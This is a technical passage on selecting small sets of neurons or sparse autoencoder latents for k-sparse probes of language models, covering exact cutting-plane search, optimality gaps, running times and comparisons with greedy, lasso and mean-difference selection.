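It would be less certain to finish in 100 seconds. The synthetic labels come from a model with ten evenly spaced variables, each with a weight of 1, so there is a clear small set to find. A layer may contain no such set for a given property. The three papers report results on synthetic data and on data about customer transactions, cancer drugs and drug discovery, but not on language model activations. They also don't compare their solvers with the cutting-plane method that OSP uses.

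All three solvers need a smooth loss. Logistic loss qualifies, and the 2025 paper also lists the squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yt)². The ordinary hinge loss that OSP uses does not qualify because it has a corner at yt = 1. The guarantee of linear convergence also requires a strictly convex loss. The squared hinge loss is flat beyond the margin, so the guarantee does not cover it, but its lower bounds are still valid. Logistic loss would also let the optimality proof and the final probe use the same loss, unlike in OSP.

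Class weights are easy to add, although the papers' objectives don't include them. The weights only rescale the gradient of each token's loss and change the loss's conjugate by a simple rule, which the 2025 paper lists.

The objectives also have no intercept. For squared loss, subtracting the average from each neuron's activations and from the labels has the same effect as an intercept. With class weights, these must be weighted averages. For logistic loss, a researcher could add a column with the value 10 on every token, mark it as selected from the start, and raise k by one. The ridge penalty on the intercept is then 1/100 of the penalty on a neuron weight of the same size. A larger constant would reduce the penalty further, but also force the gradient method to take smaller steps.

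The solvers also require a limit M on the size of each weight, and they prove optimality only among probes that respect it. The 2026 papers set M = 10 for DOROTHEA, and Liu and Lodi describe this as large enough not to affect the selected models. To guarantee that, M can be set with the safe formula √(2γU), which gives M = 40 when U is the logistic loss of the all-zero probe, 2,300 × log 2 or about 1,594. A better support lowers U and therefore the safe M, so a researcher can run a quick heuristic first and compute M from its result.

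### Collecting all the near-optimal sets

Liu and Lodi also use their solver to list the Rashomon set, which contains every support whose objective is within a chosen percentage of the optimum. Only the rule for dropping nodes changes. With a 10% margin, the solver drops a node only if its bound exceeds 1.1 times U, and it saves every support it finds below that threshold. If there are too many, it can instead return the best 1,000 and prove that no others are better.

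In the example at γ = 1.25, a margin of 10% sets the threshold at 1.39, and only {A, B} qualifies. A margin of 50% raises the threshold to 1.90. The branch without B has a bound of 1.858, which is below this threshold, so the solver must explore that branch and also finds {A, C}.

Collecting many of the best supports is useful when two neurons carry nearly the same signal. In a synthetic test with 1,000 variables, the labels depended on variable 600, but the best model used its neighbour, variable 599. The two variables had similar importance scores across the 1,000 best supports, so a reader would see that they are almost interchangeable.

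The collection also helps with the mismatch between the training objective and F1. On DOROTHEA, Liu and Lodi scored the 1,000 best supports by accuracy and by how well they ranked positives above negatives, without running the search again. A researcher could do the same with F1. Choosing the highest F1 among 1,000 probes would favour some that scored well by chance, so the final score has to come from a separate set of tokens.

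## Running time, time limits and unfinished searches

Gurnee and colleagues ran OSP with the cutting-plane method before the solvers timed in the previous section's table appeared in 2025 and 2026. The method's running time depends less on the size of the data than on how clearly one small set of variables stands out in the data.

### Why more tokens can make the search faster

Bertsimas and colleagues tested this with logistic loss on synthetic data with 1,000 variables, 30 of which determined the labels. Neighbouring variables had a correlation of 0.3, and the number of samples varied from 100 to 1,300. The solver added thousands of cuts and hit its three-minute limit when there were few samples, but it needed fewer than 20 cuts and finished in a few seconds when there were many.

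The likely reason is that the extra loss of a wrong set grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, while the advantage a set can gain by chance grows only about as fast as the square root of that number. In a small sample, many wrong sets therefore come close to the best objective, and the solver has to raise the lower bound on all of them before it can stop.

The pattern was the same with hinge loss. The loss may not be the only reason the hinge test needed fewer cuts, because the labels also differed. In the logistic test, the researchers drew each label at random with a probability that depended on the 30 variables. In the hinge test, the variables determined every label exactly, which makes the right set easier to identify.

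In both tests, γ was inversely proportional to the number of samples. A researcher who adds tokens but keeps γ fixed may lose part of the speedup.

For regression the change is more abrupt. *Sparse High-Dimensional Regression* (Bertsimas and Van Parys, 2017) reports tests with 2,000 variables, ten of them relevant, and very little noise. The search became fast at about 120 samples, which is also where it began to find all ten variables. The time grew in proportion to the number of possible supports below such a threshold, but only linearly with the number of samples above it. *Sparse Hierarchical Regression with Polynomials* (2017) describes a similar threshold at about 600 samples for a problem with 3,276 candidate terms. A few cuts were enough above that threshold, while the number needed below it seemed to be exponential.

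### Other causes of a slow search

**Larger k.** Bertsimas and Van Parys found that the threshold depends mainly on the number of samples per relevant variable, so a larger set needs more data. With a probe, there may also be no true number of neurons. If the eighth neuron barely improves the fit, many candidates for the eighth place are almost tied, and the solver has to separate them. Still, when Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2019) raised k from 5 to 1,000 in *Sparse Regression*, the time increased at most polynomially.

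In the same 2019 tests, running time grew almost linearly with the number of candidate variables when the number of samples grew along with it. In the 2017 regression tests, going from 5,000 to 15,000 variables hardly changed the threshold.

The exact search took much longer when the ridge term was weaker (larger γ). With 5,000 variables, 50 of them relevant, it took less than ten seconds at small values of γ, but the time rose steeply towards the 600-second limit as γ increased.

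**A weak signal.** Noise generally lengthened the search and moved the threshold to larger samples.

Bertsimas and colleagues found no strong effect of correlation on running time in their regression tests, although one would expect correlated neurons to slow the search because they produce many sets of similar quality. The cuts may explain this. An exact copy of a selected neuron has the same slope as the original, so the cut from the original support already gives the true objective value of the support with the copy in the original's place, and the solver need not fit it. For a near copy, the bound is slightly too low, which may require a few extra fits. The tests covered only correlation that fades with the distance between variables, so the search could be slower in a layer where dozens of neurons respond to the same topic.

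OSP probably had enough tokens on the Pythia models, and a weak signal is a more plausible reason it was slow. The political party data set, for example, has 3,000 examples before the held-out share is removed, or 375 per neuron for an eight-neuron probe. The regression search needed about 12 samples per relevant variable. However, that test had almost no noise, and its labels were constructed from a small set of variables. Neither condition is guaranteed for text properties, so their signal may be weaker.

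### The 60-second limit and the total budget

Gurnee and colleagues limited each OSP search to 60 seconds, and searches frequently reached this limit, especially at larger k. The average times they report are below, with the total time for a full survey of seven models. The survey takes 116,800 searches, one for each combination of the models' 146 layers, 100 properties and eight values of k.

| Method | Average time | Time for 116,800 searches |
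|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.29 s | 9.5 hours |
| L1 probe | 7.8 s | 10.5 days |
| Mutual information | 32.2 s | 44 days |
| OSP | 53.0 s | 72 days |

Mutual information measures how much knowing a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. OSP was the slowest method even though it had a much shorter list of candidates.

These totals assume that each average covers a single search, meaning one model, layer, property and value of k. The paper does not specify this. If the 53 seconds covered all eight values of k, the OSP total would fall to about nine days. But then at most 11% of the searches could have run for the full 60 seconds, which fits poorly with the searches frequently reaching that limit.

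Under the other reading, if the searches that finished took ten seconds on average, about 86% of all searches must have run out of time for the overall average to be 53 seconds. The true share could be lower if the reported time includes other work, such as preparing the data. Even so, many of the supports in the OSP results were probably not proven optimal.

The searches are independent, so 100 processors could finish the 72 days of computing in about 17 hours. Another option is to run fewer searches. Gurnee and colleagues suggest using a fast heuristic to find the relevant layers and neurons, then an exact method to improve and verify the result. If the mean difference were used to choose one layer per model and property, 5,600 exact searches would remain, taking about three and a half days on one machine. However, the heuristic might choose the wrong layer.

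### Reading a search that ran out of time

A solver often finds the best support long before it can prove that no other is better. In one synthetic run with 600 samples, Bertsimas and colleagues found that the upper bound reached its final value quickly, and most of the remaining time went into raising the lower bound. *Certifiably Optimal Sparse Inverse Covariance Estimation* (2019) reports the same pattern for a related problem, estimating which pairs of variables are directly linked. Larger samples made the proof much faster in that problem but had less effect on the time needed to find the solution.

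This is a reason to keep the support from an unfinished search, but not to call it optimal. The evidence comes from synthetic problems with a true sparse answer, and an upper bound that has stopped falling could start again.

With U for the upper bound and L for the lower bound, a researcher can report two figures:

gap = U − L, and relative gap = (U − L)/U

U must come from a complete fit on the support. Solvers usually list L as the best bound. In the plain loop, L is the η from the latest master problem, provided the solver solved that problem to optimality. If that η is negative, L is 0.

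The search with lazy constraints on the eight tokens, with k = 2 and γ = 1.25, would give these reports if it stopped at different points:

| Stopped after | Best pair so far | U | L | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second fit | {A, C} | 1.858 | 0 | 100% |
| Third fit | {A, B} | 1.267 | 0.389 | 69% |
| End of search | {A, B} | 1.267 | 1.267 | 0% |

The best pair found so far is wrong after the second fit and right after the third. The gap is open both times, and the user cannot tell from the solver's output whether the pair is right.

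A small relative gap can also be misleading if the probe is poor. With balanced class weights and hinge loss, the empty probe, whose weights are all zero, has an objective equal to the number of tokens. Suppose there are 1,000 tokens and a search stops with U = 950 and L = 900. The relative gap is only about 5%, but the support found improves on the empty probe by 50, while another might improve on it by up to 100. Reporting the empty probe's objective next to the two bounds helps.

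Two supports with no neurons in common can have almost equal objective values, so a small gap also does not mean that the best support contains nearly the same neurons as the one found.

An unfinished search can still prove that a particular neuron belongs to every optimal support. After the second fit in the example, the two cuts show that every pair without A has an objective value of at least 2.095, while {A, C} has already reached 1.858. So A must be in the best pair, although the search has not yet found that pair. A researcher can test any neuron this way by excluding it and checking whether the lower bound rises above U. If it does, every optimal support contains that neuron.

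A researcher can accurately describe the result of an unfinished search as "the best support of size five found in 60 seconds among 50 candidates, with a relative gap of 4%". The report should also include γ and the hardware, because a faster machine may return a different support within the same time limit. In a survey, researchers should give the share of searches that closed the gap at each k, so that readers can tell whether most of the results are proven optimal or only those for small k.

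### What to change first

The first changes to try are those that keep the optimization problem the same. Additional starting cuts are likely to help more than a better warm start. Searches for different k can share both cuts and bounds. A search for at most five neurons allows every support of four, so a lower bound for k = 5 is also valid for k = 4, and the best support of four gives an upper bound for k = 5. Another option is a solver with tighter node bounds, like those in the previous section.

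The time limit may be too short. In their 2019 comparison, Bertsimas and colleagues allowed 60 seconds for regression and 180 seconds for classification, partly because of how long each support took to evaluate. If each cut requires a fit that takes half a second, a 60-second limit allows at most 120 cuts, and a hard problem may need thousands.

With k = 3 and a list of 50, a researcher never has to accept an open gap, because trying every triple takes about 20 seconds at the speed assumed earlier. Trying every set of four would take just under four minutes.

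When there are few labelled tokens per neuron, it is worth collecting more and reducing γ in proportion. Once the data clearly favour one set of neurons, extra tokens only make each fit slower. Bertsimas and Van Parys report 21 seconds for a regression with 10,000 samples and 50,000 variables, but 310 seconds with 100,000 samples. For very large samples, *Stochastic Cutting Planes for Data-Driven Optimization* (2021) proposes computing each cut from a random subset. At one million samples, this was over 30 times faster and reached the same solution. But a cut computed from a subset may not be a valid lower bound for the full data, so a strict proof still needs cuts that hold for all the tokens.

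If the search still does not finish, the next step is to reduce k. A researcher can report a proved set of three alongside an unproved set of eight, since both are useful. Shortening the list should come later because it weakens the claim, and the near-linear growth in the regression tests suggests that halving the list may save only about half the time. A safe screening rule can shorten the list without weakening the claim, though it may not remove anything.

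### Why a stronger ridge term changes the question

Lowering γ is often the easiest way to make a search finish, but the solver then proves optimality for a different objective. In the eight-token example, a low γ changes the best pair from {A, B} to {A, C}.

With hinge loss and balanced classes, the best set at a small enough γ is the one the prefilter's ranking already gives, and the search is easy because the neurons hardly interact. A researcher who lowers γ until every search finishes may therefore use weeks of computing time to confirm a ranking that takes a fraction of a second to compute.

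A proof of optimality at a small γ does not carry over to a larger γ. Raising γ lowers the penalty on every probe, so the objective of every support falls or stays the same, and the earlier lower bound may be too high.

Small values of γ, which mean a strong ridge term, make the search fast, and Bertsimas and colleagues point out in the 2019 paper that they also suit noisy data. The choice of γ should rest on validation data. In the doubling search over γ described earlier, each support can serve as the warm start for the next value. If the search finishes at the value that performs best in validation, the support is proved optimal for the intended γ. If it does not, the support found at that value should be reported with its gap, and the largest γ at which the gap closed can be listed beside it with its own support. If the two supports match, the conclusion is more credible, though still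 not proved.

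## How optimal sets compare with ranked, greedy and lasso selections

An exact search is worth its cost only if cheaper methods choose worse neurons. The usual alternatives are these:

- Ranking keeps the k neurons with the highest individual scores, such as mean difference or mutual information.
- Forward selection, a greedy method, starts with no neurons and repeatedly adds the one that improves the fit most.
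- The lasso lets neurons into the probe one after another as its L1 penalty falls, so a researcher can keep the first k.
- L1-probe ranking fits the same kind of probe at one chosen penalty and keeps the k neurons with the largest weights.
- Adaptive thresholding, which Gurnee and colleagues proposed alongside OSP, fits a probe on many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, and refits until k are left.
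- Local swaps start from any set of k and exchange one member for an outside neuron whenever that lowers the objective.

Gurnee and colleagues recommend the mean difference for experiments that must run very fast, adaptive thresholding for a wide range of k, and OSP when the researcher needs a formal guarantee.

### Choosing two of the seven neurons

The eight-token example shows how these methods can disagree. The comparison below uses R², the share of the label's variance that a least-squares fit explains. The pair {A, B} has an R² of 1 because A − 2B equals y on every token. The lasso and the L1 ranking use neurons with a standard deviation of 1 and minimize half the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights.

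| Method | Neurons chosen | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by scaled mean difference | C, A | 0.556 |
| Ranking by mutual information | A, C | 0.556 |
| Forward selection | C, A | 0.556 |
| First two neurons on the lasso path | C, A | 0.556 |
| L1-probe ranking, λ = 0.12 | C, A | 0.556 |
| L1-probe ranking, λ = 0.08 | A, B | 1 |
| Pruning from all seven neurons | A, B | 1 |
| Forward selection and one swap | A, B | 1 |
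| Exact search | A, B | 1 |

Forward selection starts with C, which has an R² of 0.5 by itself. Adding A raises this to 5/9, and adding any other neuron leaves it at 0.5. B helps only once A is in the set, and by then the set already has its two neurons. If the search had started from A, it would have added B next. A beam search that keeps the two best single neurons, C and A, would therefore find {A, B}.

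Mutual information ranks A first because A's value completely determines the label. A is always 3 or −1 on positive tokens and 1 or −3 on negative ones. A linear probe on A alone cannot separate the classes, because they alternate along the scale and the probe has only one cut-off.

On the lasso path, C enters at λ = 0.707, A at 0.327 and B at 0.132. Below 0.132 all three have nonzero weights, and their order changes as λ falls:

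| λ | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.34 | −0.19 | 0.48 |
| 0.10 | 0.66 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| 0.08 | 0.97 | −0.79 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 2.08 | −1.85 | 0.04 |

The L1 ranking places B above C, and so selects {A, B}, at any penalty below λ ≈ 0.105. The lasso never returns exactly that pair. The penalty shrinks the weights on A and B, which leaves part of the label unexplained. C correlates with that part, so a small weight on C lowers the objective at every penalty above zero.

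Pruning works because it starts with A and B both in the probe. With the ridge term at γ = 1.25, the seven-neuron probe has weights of 0.53 on A, −0.96 on B, 0.22 on C and zero on the distractors. The first cut removes the distractors and the second removes C. Pruning can fail when a neuron has near copies, because they split its weight and can all look unimportant. Removing neurons in stages and refitting each time reduces this problem, because the remaining copies take over the weight of those removed.

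A single swap corrects the result of forward selection. Removing C from {A, C} leaves B as the neuron outside the set with the steepest slope, and adding B gives {A, B}.

All of this assumes a weak ridge term. With squared loss and a stronger ridge term (γ below about 0.56), {A, C} is the best pair, and forward selection finds it.

The example also shows that no fixed ranking can be right for every k. A ranking gives nested sets, so its top two neurons include its top one, but here the best single neuron is C and the best pair does not contain it. Forward selection also produces nested sets, while an exact search solves each k separately.

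### When greedy selection is provably close

Forward selection fails in the example because the value of B depends on A. If a neuron's gain could only shrink as the set grows, the total gain would be submodular, and forward selection would always reach at least 63% of the best possible total. Neurons that correct each other violate this condition, but a weaker guarantee holds if the violation is mild.

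Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, measure how badly the condition fails. Let L be the set that forward selection has built so far and S the best set of k neurons. Their ratio is

θ = (sum of the gains from adding each neuron of S to L separately) / (gain from adding all of S to L at once)

The guarantee then follows in three steps:

1. The separate gains add up to at least θ times the joint gain, and the joint gain is at least the distance between the current fit and the best fit.
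2. Forward selection takes the largest single gain available, which is at least 1/k of that sum. Each step therefore closes at least a share θ/k of the remaining distance.
3. After k steps, at most (1 − θ/k)^k of the distance is left, and this is no more than e^(−θ).

Forward selection therefore reaches at least 1 − e^(−θ) of the best gain, where θ is the smallest ratio at any step. In the example, A alone has a gain of 0.2 and B a gain of 0, but together they have a gain of 1, so the first ratio is 0.2. Once C is in the set, A adds 0.056 and B adds nothing, while the two together add 0.5. The ratio falls to 0.11, which guarantees an R² of only about 0.105. Forward selection reaches 0.556, well above the guarantee but far below the 1 that A and B reach together.

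Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues (2018), in *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity*, extended this argument from least squares to other losses, including logistic loss. They show that θ is at least m/M, where m is the smallest and M the largest curvature of the objective over small sets of variables. Curvature is small in a direction where changing several weights together hardly affects the fit. This happens when neurons are strongly correlated, as A and B are in the example, with a correlation of 0.89.

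The ridge term adds 1/γ to every curvature, so a small γ moves m/M towards 1. Forward selection is therefore provably close to optimal when shrinkage is strong, which is also when the exact solver finishes fastest. An exact search could make a real difference only when shrinkage is weak and neurons are correlated, where the greedy guarantee is weak.

A researcher can check forward selection's guarantee on a short list of neurons. For least squares with scaled neurons and no ridge term, the smallest eigenvalue of the list's correlation matrix is a valid lower bound on θ, and it is 0.051 for the seven neurons in the example. Fifty neurons from one layer are likely to include some that nearly duplicate each other, which would make the smallest eigenvalue close to zero and the guarantee very weak. Forward selection may still do well on such a list, but the theory does not prove it.

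### F1 scores on the Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues compared several selection methods on real neurons. After each method chose its k neurons, they fitted a new logistic probe on those neurons and computed its F1 score on held-out text. Differences in F1 between methods therefore come from which neurons each method chose, not from how it sets weights.

| k | Random neurons | Mean difference | Mutual information | L1 ranking | OSP |
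|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.573 | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.818 | 0.831 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.857 | 0.851 | 0.853 | 0.861 |
| 3 | 0.663 | 0.867 | 0.863 | 0.871 | 0.876 |
| 4 | 0.690 | 0.874 | 0.869 | 0.882 | 0.884 |
| 5 | 0.712 | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.890 | 0.891 |
| 6 | 0.729 | 0.884 | 0.880 | 0.897 | 0.896 |
| 7 | 0.743 | 0.887 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 0.899 |
| 8 | 0.755 | 0.890 | 0.886 | 0.906 | 0.902 |

Each score is an average over models and properties, using the best layer for each combination. The comparison leaves out adaptive thresholding and forward selection.

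OSP has the highest average F1 from k = 2 to k = 5, leading the next best method by 0.005 at k = 3 and 0.001 at k = 5. From k = 6 the L1 ranking is ahead. The gap between OSP and mean difference grows from 0.004 at k = 2 to 0.012 at k = 8. Adding a third neuron to a pair chosen by mean difference raises F1 by 0.010, so exact selection improves F1 about as much as one extra neuron does.

The L1 ranking is the weakest of the four real methods at k = 1. A neuron's weight in a large probe depends on the information the other neurons provide, so the neuron with the largest weight may not be the best one by itself. This stops being a disadvantage as k grows, because a larger set can include neurons that are useful together.

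The random neurons do surprisingly well, with an F1 of 0.755 at k = 8. They presumably came from the 1,024 neurons that passed the mean difference filter, which is half of a layer in the smallest model but 6% in the largest. They may therefore have been chosen at random from neurons whose activations already differed between the classes.

### Why the table does not settle the matter

The L1 ranking and OSP ran under different conditions. OSP had a shorter candidate list, a time limit and a strong ridge term. It also selected neurons with hinge loss, although the final probe used logistic loss. The L1 ranking used logistic loss for both steps.

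The ridge term may also be part of the reason OSP and the mean difference have similar scores, because strong shrinkage favours the neurons that the mean difference ranks highly.

These four differences probably all lower OSP's scores, so the table may understate how well a finished exact search could do on the longer list, though we can't tell from the table by how much. However, such a search would also have more chances to fit random patterns in the training tokens, because it considers every possible set.

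The table reports each method's score in its best layer, so it may compare scores from different layers. For example, the mean difference might do best in layer 5 and OSP in layer 9. This suits a researcher who wants the best available probe, but it gives little evidence of whether two methods agree on a given layer.

### Similar scores with different neurons

Probes that use two different sets of neurons can have almost the same F1 even if the sets have no neurons in common. For example, if two neurons in a layer both respond to French text, one method may select the first and another the second. This difference doesn't matter if the goal is a good classifier, but it does if the goal is to identify which neurons represent French.

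Sets that share neurons can also differ in F1. In the eight-token example, {A, C} and {A, B} share one of their two neurons, but with a least-squares fit and a cut-off at zero, {A, C} has an F1 of 0.75 and {A, B} has an F1 of 1.

Gurnee and colleagues report how much the methods differ in F1 but not how often they choose different neurons. None of the later studies of language model activations described at the end of this section uses an exact search, so they cannot show how often exact sets differ from the others either.

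A fairly small experiment would supply it. A researcher could test 100 properties in each of the 16 layers of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, keeping the same 50 candidates for every method. Trying every set of three takes about 20 seconds at the speed assumed earlier, so all 1,600 combinations of layer and property would take roughly nine hours, with no time limit and no remaining optimality gaps. Every method would use the same training tokens, scaling and γ, and the exact search would use logistic loss so that selection and scoring use the same loss.

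For each combination, the researcher would record three numbers:

- how many neurons each method's set shares with the exact set
- how much higher its training objective is
- how much lower or higher its F1 is on held-out tokens

Two random sets of three neurons from a list of 50 share only 0.18 neurons on average, which gives a floor for the overlap between methods. Repeating the exact search on different tokens gives a ceiling. If two exact searches agree on only two of three neurons, a ranking that also shares two with the exact set is doing as well as one could expect. It would also help to count separately the cases where the two methods picked different members of a highly correlated pair, since those disagreements reflect duplicate neurons more than differences between the methods.

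Running the experiment at several values of γ would test the greedy guarantee's prediction that the sets should agree under strong shrinkage and diverge as shrinkage weakens.

### Comparisons from statistics

Statisticians have compared these methods more directly, mostly on simulated data where they know which variables matter. The results depend heavily on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the true signal divided by the variance of the noise.

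*Extended Comparisons* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017) varied the signal-to-noise ratio from 0.05, where even a perfect model could explain only about 5% of the variance, to 6, where it could explain 86%. Best subset selection generally predicted better than the lasso at high ratios and worse at low ones. Forward selection performed about as well as best subset selection throughout. A simplified relaxed lasso performed best overall. It uses the lasso to choose the variables, then mixes the lasso's weights with those from a least-squares refit on the same variables.

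Shrinkage explains much of this. The best-subset method in that comparison had no ridge term, which makes it prone to overfitting when signals are weak, so its poor results do not carry over directly to OSP. The relaxed lasso is similar to the L1 ranking in the Pythia study, since both choose variables with an L1 penalty and then refit. This may partly explain why the L1 ranking did so well there.

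Forward selection did well in those simulations, which is encouraging for probes, but the simulations did not deliberately include pairs like A and B. How often such pairs occur among real neurons has to be measured, though superposition gives some reason to expect them.

The 2019 regression comparison by Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys instead tested whether each method finds the true variables and nothing else as the sample grows. It covered the exact method, its Boolean relaxation, the lasso and two methods with nonconvex penalties. The exact method and the relaxation came closest to doing this consistently across levels of noise and correlation. The relaxation took about as long as the lasso, while the exact method took much longer. This suggests that the relaxation's rounded solution is worth testing alongside the other fast methods for probes, although the Pythia study did not include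 it.

For classification, Bertsimas and colleagues found the same difference between the lasso and exact selection. On simulated data with enough samples, both methods found all the true variables, but the lasso also kept selecting false ones, no matter how many samples they added. With too few samples, the exact search also failed to find the true variables. C is a similar false variable in the eight-token example, where it keeps a nonzero weight at every positive penalty.

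They also prove that the true support has the lowest training error, with high probability, once the sample size exceeds some threshold below

C(2 + σ²) k log(p − k)

Here p is the number of candidate variables, σ² is the noise variance and C is an unspecified constant. The theorem assumes independent, normally distributed variables that all have the same weight, so it does not describe a layer of neurons. It still shows that the requirement grows slowly with p. For k = 3, going from 50 candidates to a full layer of 16,384 multiplies the bound by only about 2.5.

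The truly relevant genes in their lung cancer data were unknown, but the exact classifiers needed less than a third as many genes as the lasso for similar accuracy. The size of a k-sparse probe is fixed in advance, so neurons the lasso selects wrongly cannot lengthen the list. They can still displace better neurons, as C does when a researcher keeps the first two neurons on the lasso path.

A better selection method does not help when no small set of neurons encodes the property. When Gurnee and colleagues tried to separate true from false factual statements, sparse probes did poorly, and scores kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where accuracy reached 90% in the best layer. A better choice of three or eight neurons would probably still have done poorly.

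### Selection rules for sparse autoencoders

Since 2023, much of the work on k-sparse probing has moved from neurons to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few entries, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. Latents often have clearer meanings than neurons. A k-sparse probe on an SAE chooses k latents instead of k neurons, and a good score at small k suggests that the SAE has latents specific to the property.

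The usual selection rule is the mean difference. In *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) average each latent over the tokens of a text, keep the k latents with the largest mean difference between the two classes, and fit a logistic probe on them. They test k = 1, 2 and 5 on 35 yes/no tasks from five data sets, with most of the analysis at k = 1. To justify the rule, they cite Gurnee and colleagues' finding that this simple, fast method performs about as well as more complex ones.

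Other studies use the same rule with small changes:

- Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, rank latents on the last token of each prompt by absolute mean difference. They then fit a logistic probe with an L1 penalty, so the final probe may use fewer than k latents. Their main experiments use k = 16 and k = 128 on 113 data sets.
- Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, select the top five latents by comparing class averages.
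- Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, use the default SAEBench test at k = 1.
- *Beyond SAEs* (2026) first divides each dictionary entry by its average activation on the inputs where it is active. For an entry that always has the same value when active, the score is then the difference in how often it fires on positive and negative examples.

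*ESSI* (2026), which works with images, takes features in order from an ordered list and sets k to the smallest number whose probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe on all of them. It finds k by binary search, which assumes that accuracy never falls as k grows.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried selecting latents by meaning. For a few tasks on which SAE probes performed poorly under a shift in the data, they took the eight latents with the largest mean difference, had a language model describe each one, and had another rank the descriptions by relevance to the task. On two tasks, a probe on the top-ranked latent alone beat a probe on all eight on the shifted data, by 0.024 and 0.052 in AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Reaching a lower training objective would not have identified those latents, because the problem appears only in data that the training set does not represent.

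None of these studies selects latents by exact search. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) comes closest to counting shared choices. It reports the share of one rule's highest-scoring SAE directions that a second rule also selects. Both rules are heuristics, so the overlap does not show how close either rule's selection is to an optimal set.

### Whether exact selection would matter for latents

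The evidence for the mean difference comes from a comparison on neurons, and latents behave differently. For example, Karvonen and colleagues test for feature absorption, in which a latent for words starting with S may fire on 95% of such words but not on the rest, because more specific latents fire on those instead.

Suppose the main latent is 1 on 95% of the positive tokens, a second latent is 1 on the remaining 5%, and a third is 1 on half of the tokens where the main one fires. None of them fires on negative tokens. The mean differences are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.475, so ranking by mean difference with k = 2 selects the main latent and the third. The third adds nothing, so the probe's F1 is 0.974. The main latent and the second would give a perfect F1. An exact search with a weak ridge term would find that pair if the prefilter had kept the second latent, but the prefilter might have dropped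 it because its score is low.

An exact search takes a modest amount of time at these values of k. At k = 1, fitting a separate probe to each of an SAE's 16,384 latents for all 35 SAEBench tasks would take just under ten minutes at 1,000 fits per second. At k = 5, with a list of 50 latents, 35 searches at OSP's average time of 53 seconds would take about half an hour. The sparse probing test currently takes three minutes per SAE after a 15-minute setup, and Karvonen and colleagues want the whole suite to finish within one to two hours. An exact version would be practical as an occasional check but not as the default. The k = 128 probes of Kantamneni and colleagues would be much harder to search for exactly, since Liu and Lodi's solver reached only k = 45 on drug-discovery data.

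OSP's advantage of 0.011 over the mean difference at k = 5 in the Pythia table could be hard to detect. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) reran the tests on the same SAE with different random seeds. In the default sparse probing test, two single runs must differ in accuracy by at least 0.035 at k = 1, and 0.012 at k = 5, for the difference to be reliable. In a version with 113 data sets, based on the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, the thresholds are 0.004 and 0.008. OSP's advantage is in F1 on neurons, while these thresholds are for accuracy on latents. Still, a gain of 0.011 would fall just below the k = 5 threshold in the default test and just above it in the larger one.

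Chanin's synthetic data, which come from a simulated model with 16,384 known features, allow a more direct test. The tasks include combinations such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098 are both active". One of the control SAEs has latents that match the first 4,096 features exactly, so the correct latents are known for any task built from those features. Chanin used these tasks to check the benchmark tests, not the selection rules. Running the mean difference, forward selection and an exact search on them would show how often each rule picks the right latents, which can't be determined from the Pythia scores or the lung cancer data.

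## Checking a selected set before drawing conclusions

When a search closes the optimality gap, it proves that no other set of at most k neurons from the candidate list has a lower training objective, for the chosen loss, ridge term and token sample. Researchers usually want to draw broader conclusions about the language model, and each of those needs its own check.

| Claim | Covered by the proof? | Check |
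|---|---|---|
| No other k candidates have a lower training objective | Yes | Closed gap |
| No other k neurons in the whole layer do | Only if a safe rule made the list | Safe screening, or a longer list |
| The same set wins at another γ or with another loss | No | Search again with the new setting |
| The probe classifies new text well | No | Refit and score on held-out tokens |
| No other set is nearly as good | No | Find the runner-up |
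| Other tokens would give the same set | No | Search again on resampled tokens |
| The neurons represent the property | No | Baselines and a look at the activations |
| The model uses the neurons | No | Silence them and measure the effect |

### Refitting and scoring

The ridge term shrinks the weights found by the search, so they are a poor guide to how well the selected neurons can separate the labels. In the eight-token example with squared loss and γ = 1/8, the best weights on {A, B} are 0.25 and −0.25, and the probe's total is exactly zero on tokens 3 to 6. A new logistic probe fitted to the same neurons with a very weak ridge term classifies all eight tokens correctly. The ridge term should not be zero, because the weights of an unpenalized logistic probe grow without limit when the classes are perfectly separable.

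The held-out tokens should come from different documents, since neighbouring tokens share a topic and a style. For the same reason, *ESSI*, the study of image features, puts all the patches of one image on the same side of the split. In their data on people, Gurnee and colleagues allowed each name at most three times, so that the probes would find neurons for general knowledge instead of particular people. If a researcher also uses held-out tokens to choose k or γ, they need a third group of tokens to measure the final F1.

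Precision and recall are more informative than F1 about what a neuron responds to. In the largest Pythia model they studied, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with high recall and low precision for passive verbs, because it is active on all of them but also on adjacent prepositions and some other past participles. Another neuron had high precision and low recall for verbs in general, because it is active on most verbs but not on passive ones. Low precision suggests that a neuron responds to a broader category than the label or to several unrelated things, while low recall suggests that it responds to a narrower category.

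A high F1 also depends on which negative examples the data set contains. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but less than half of its activations on raw text were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which were so rare among the randomly sampled negatives that they hardly affected the score. Researchers should therefore also run the chosen neurons on a large amount of unlabelled text and read a sample of the passages that activate them.

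### Choosing k

Minimizing the training objective can't determine k, because the minimum never rises when the probe may use another neuron. In the example at γ = 1.25, the minimum is 2.095 with one neuron, 1.267 with two and 0.984 with three. But two neurons already classify every token correctly, so the third only lets the probe make the same classifications with smaller weights.

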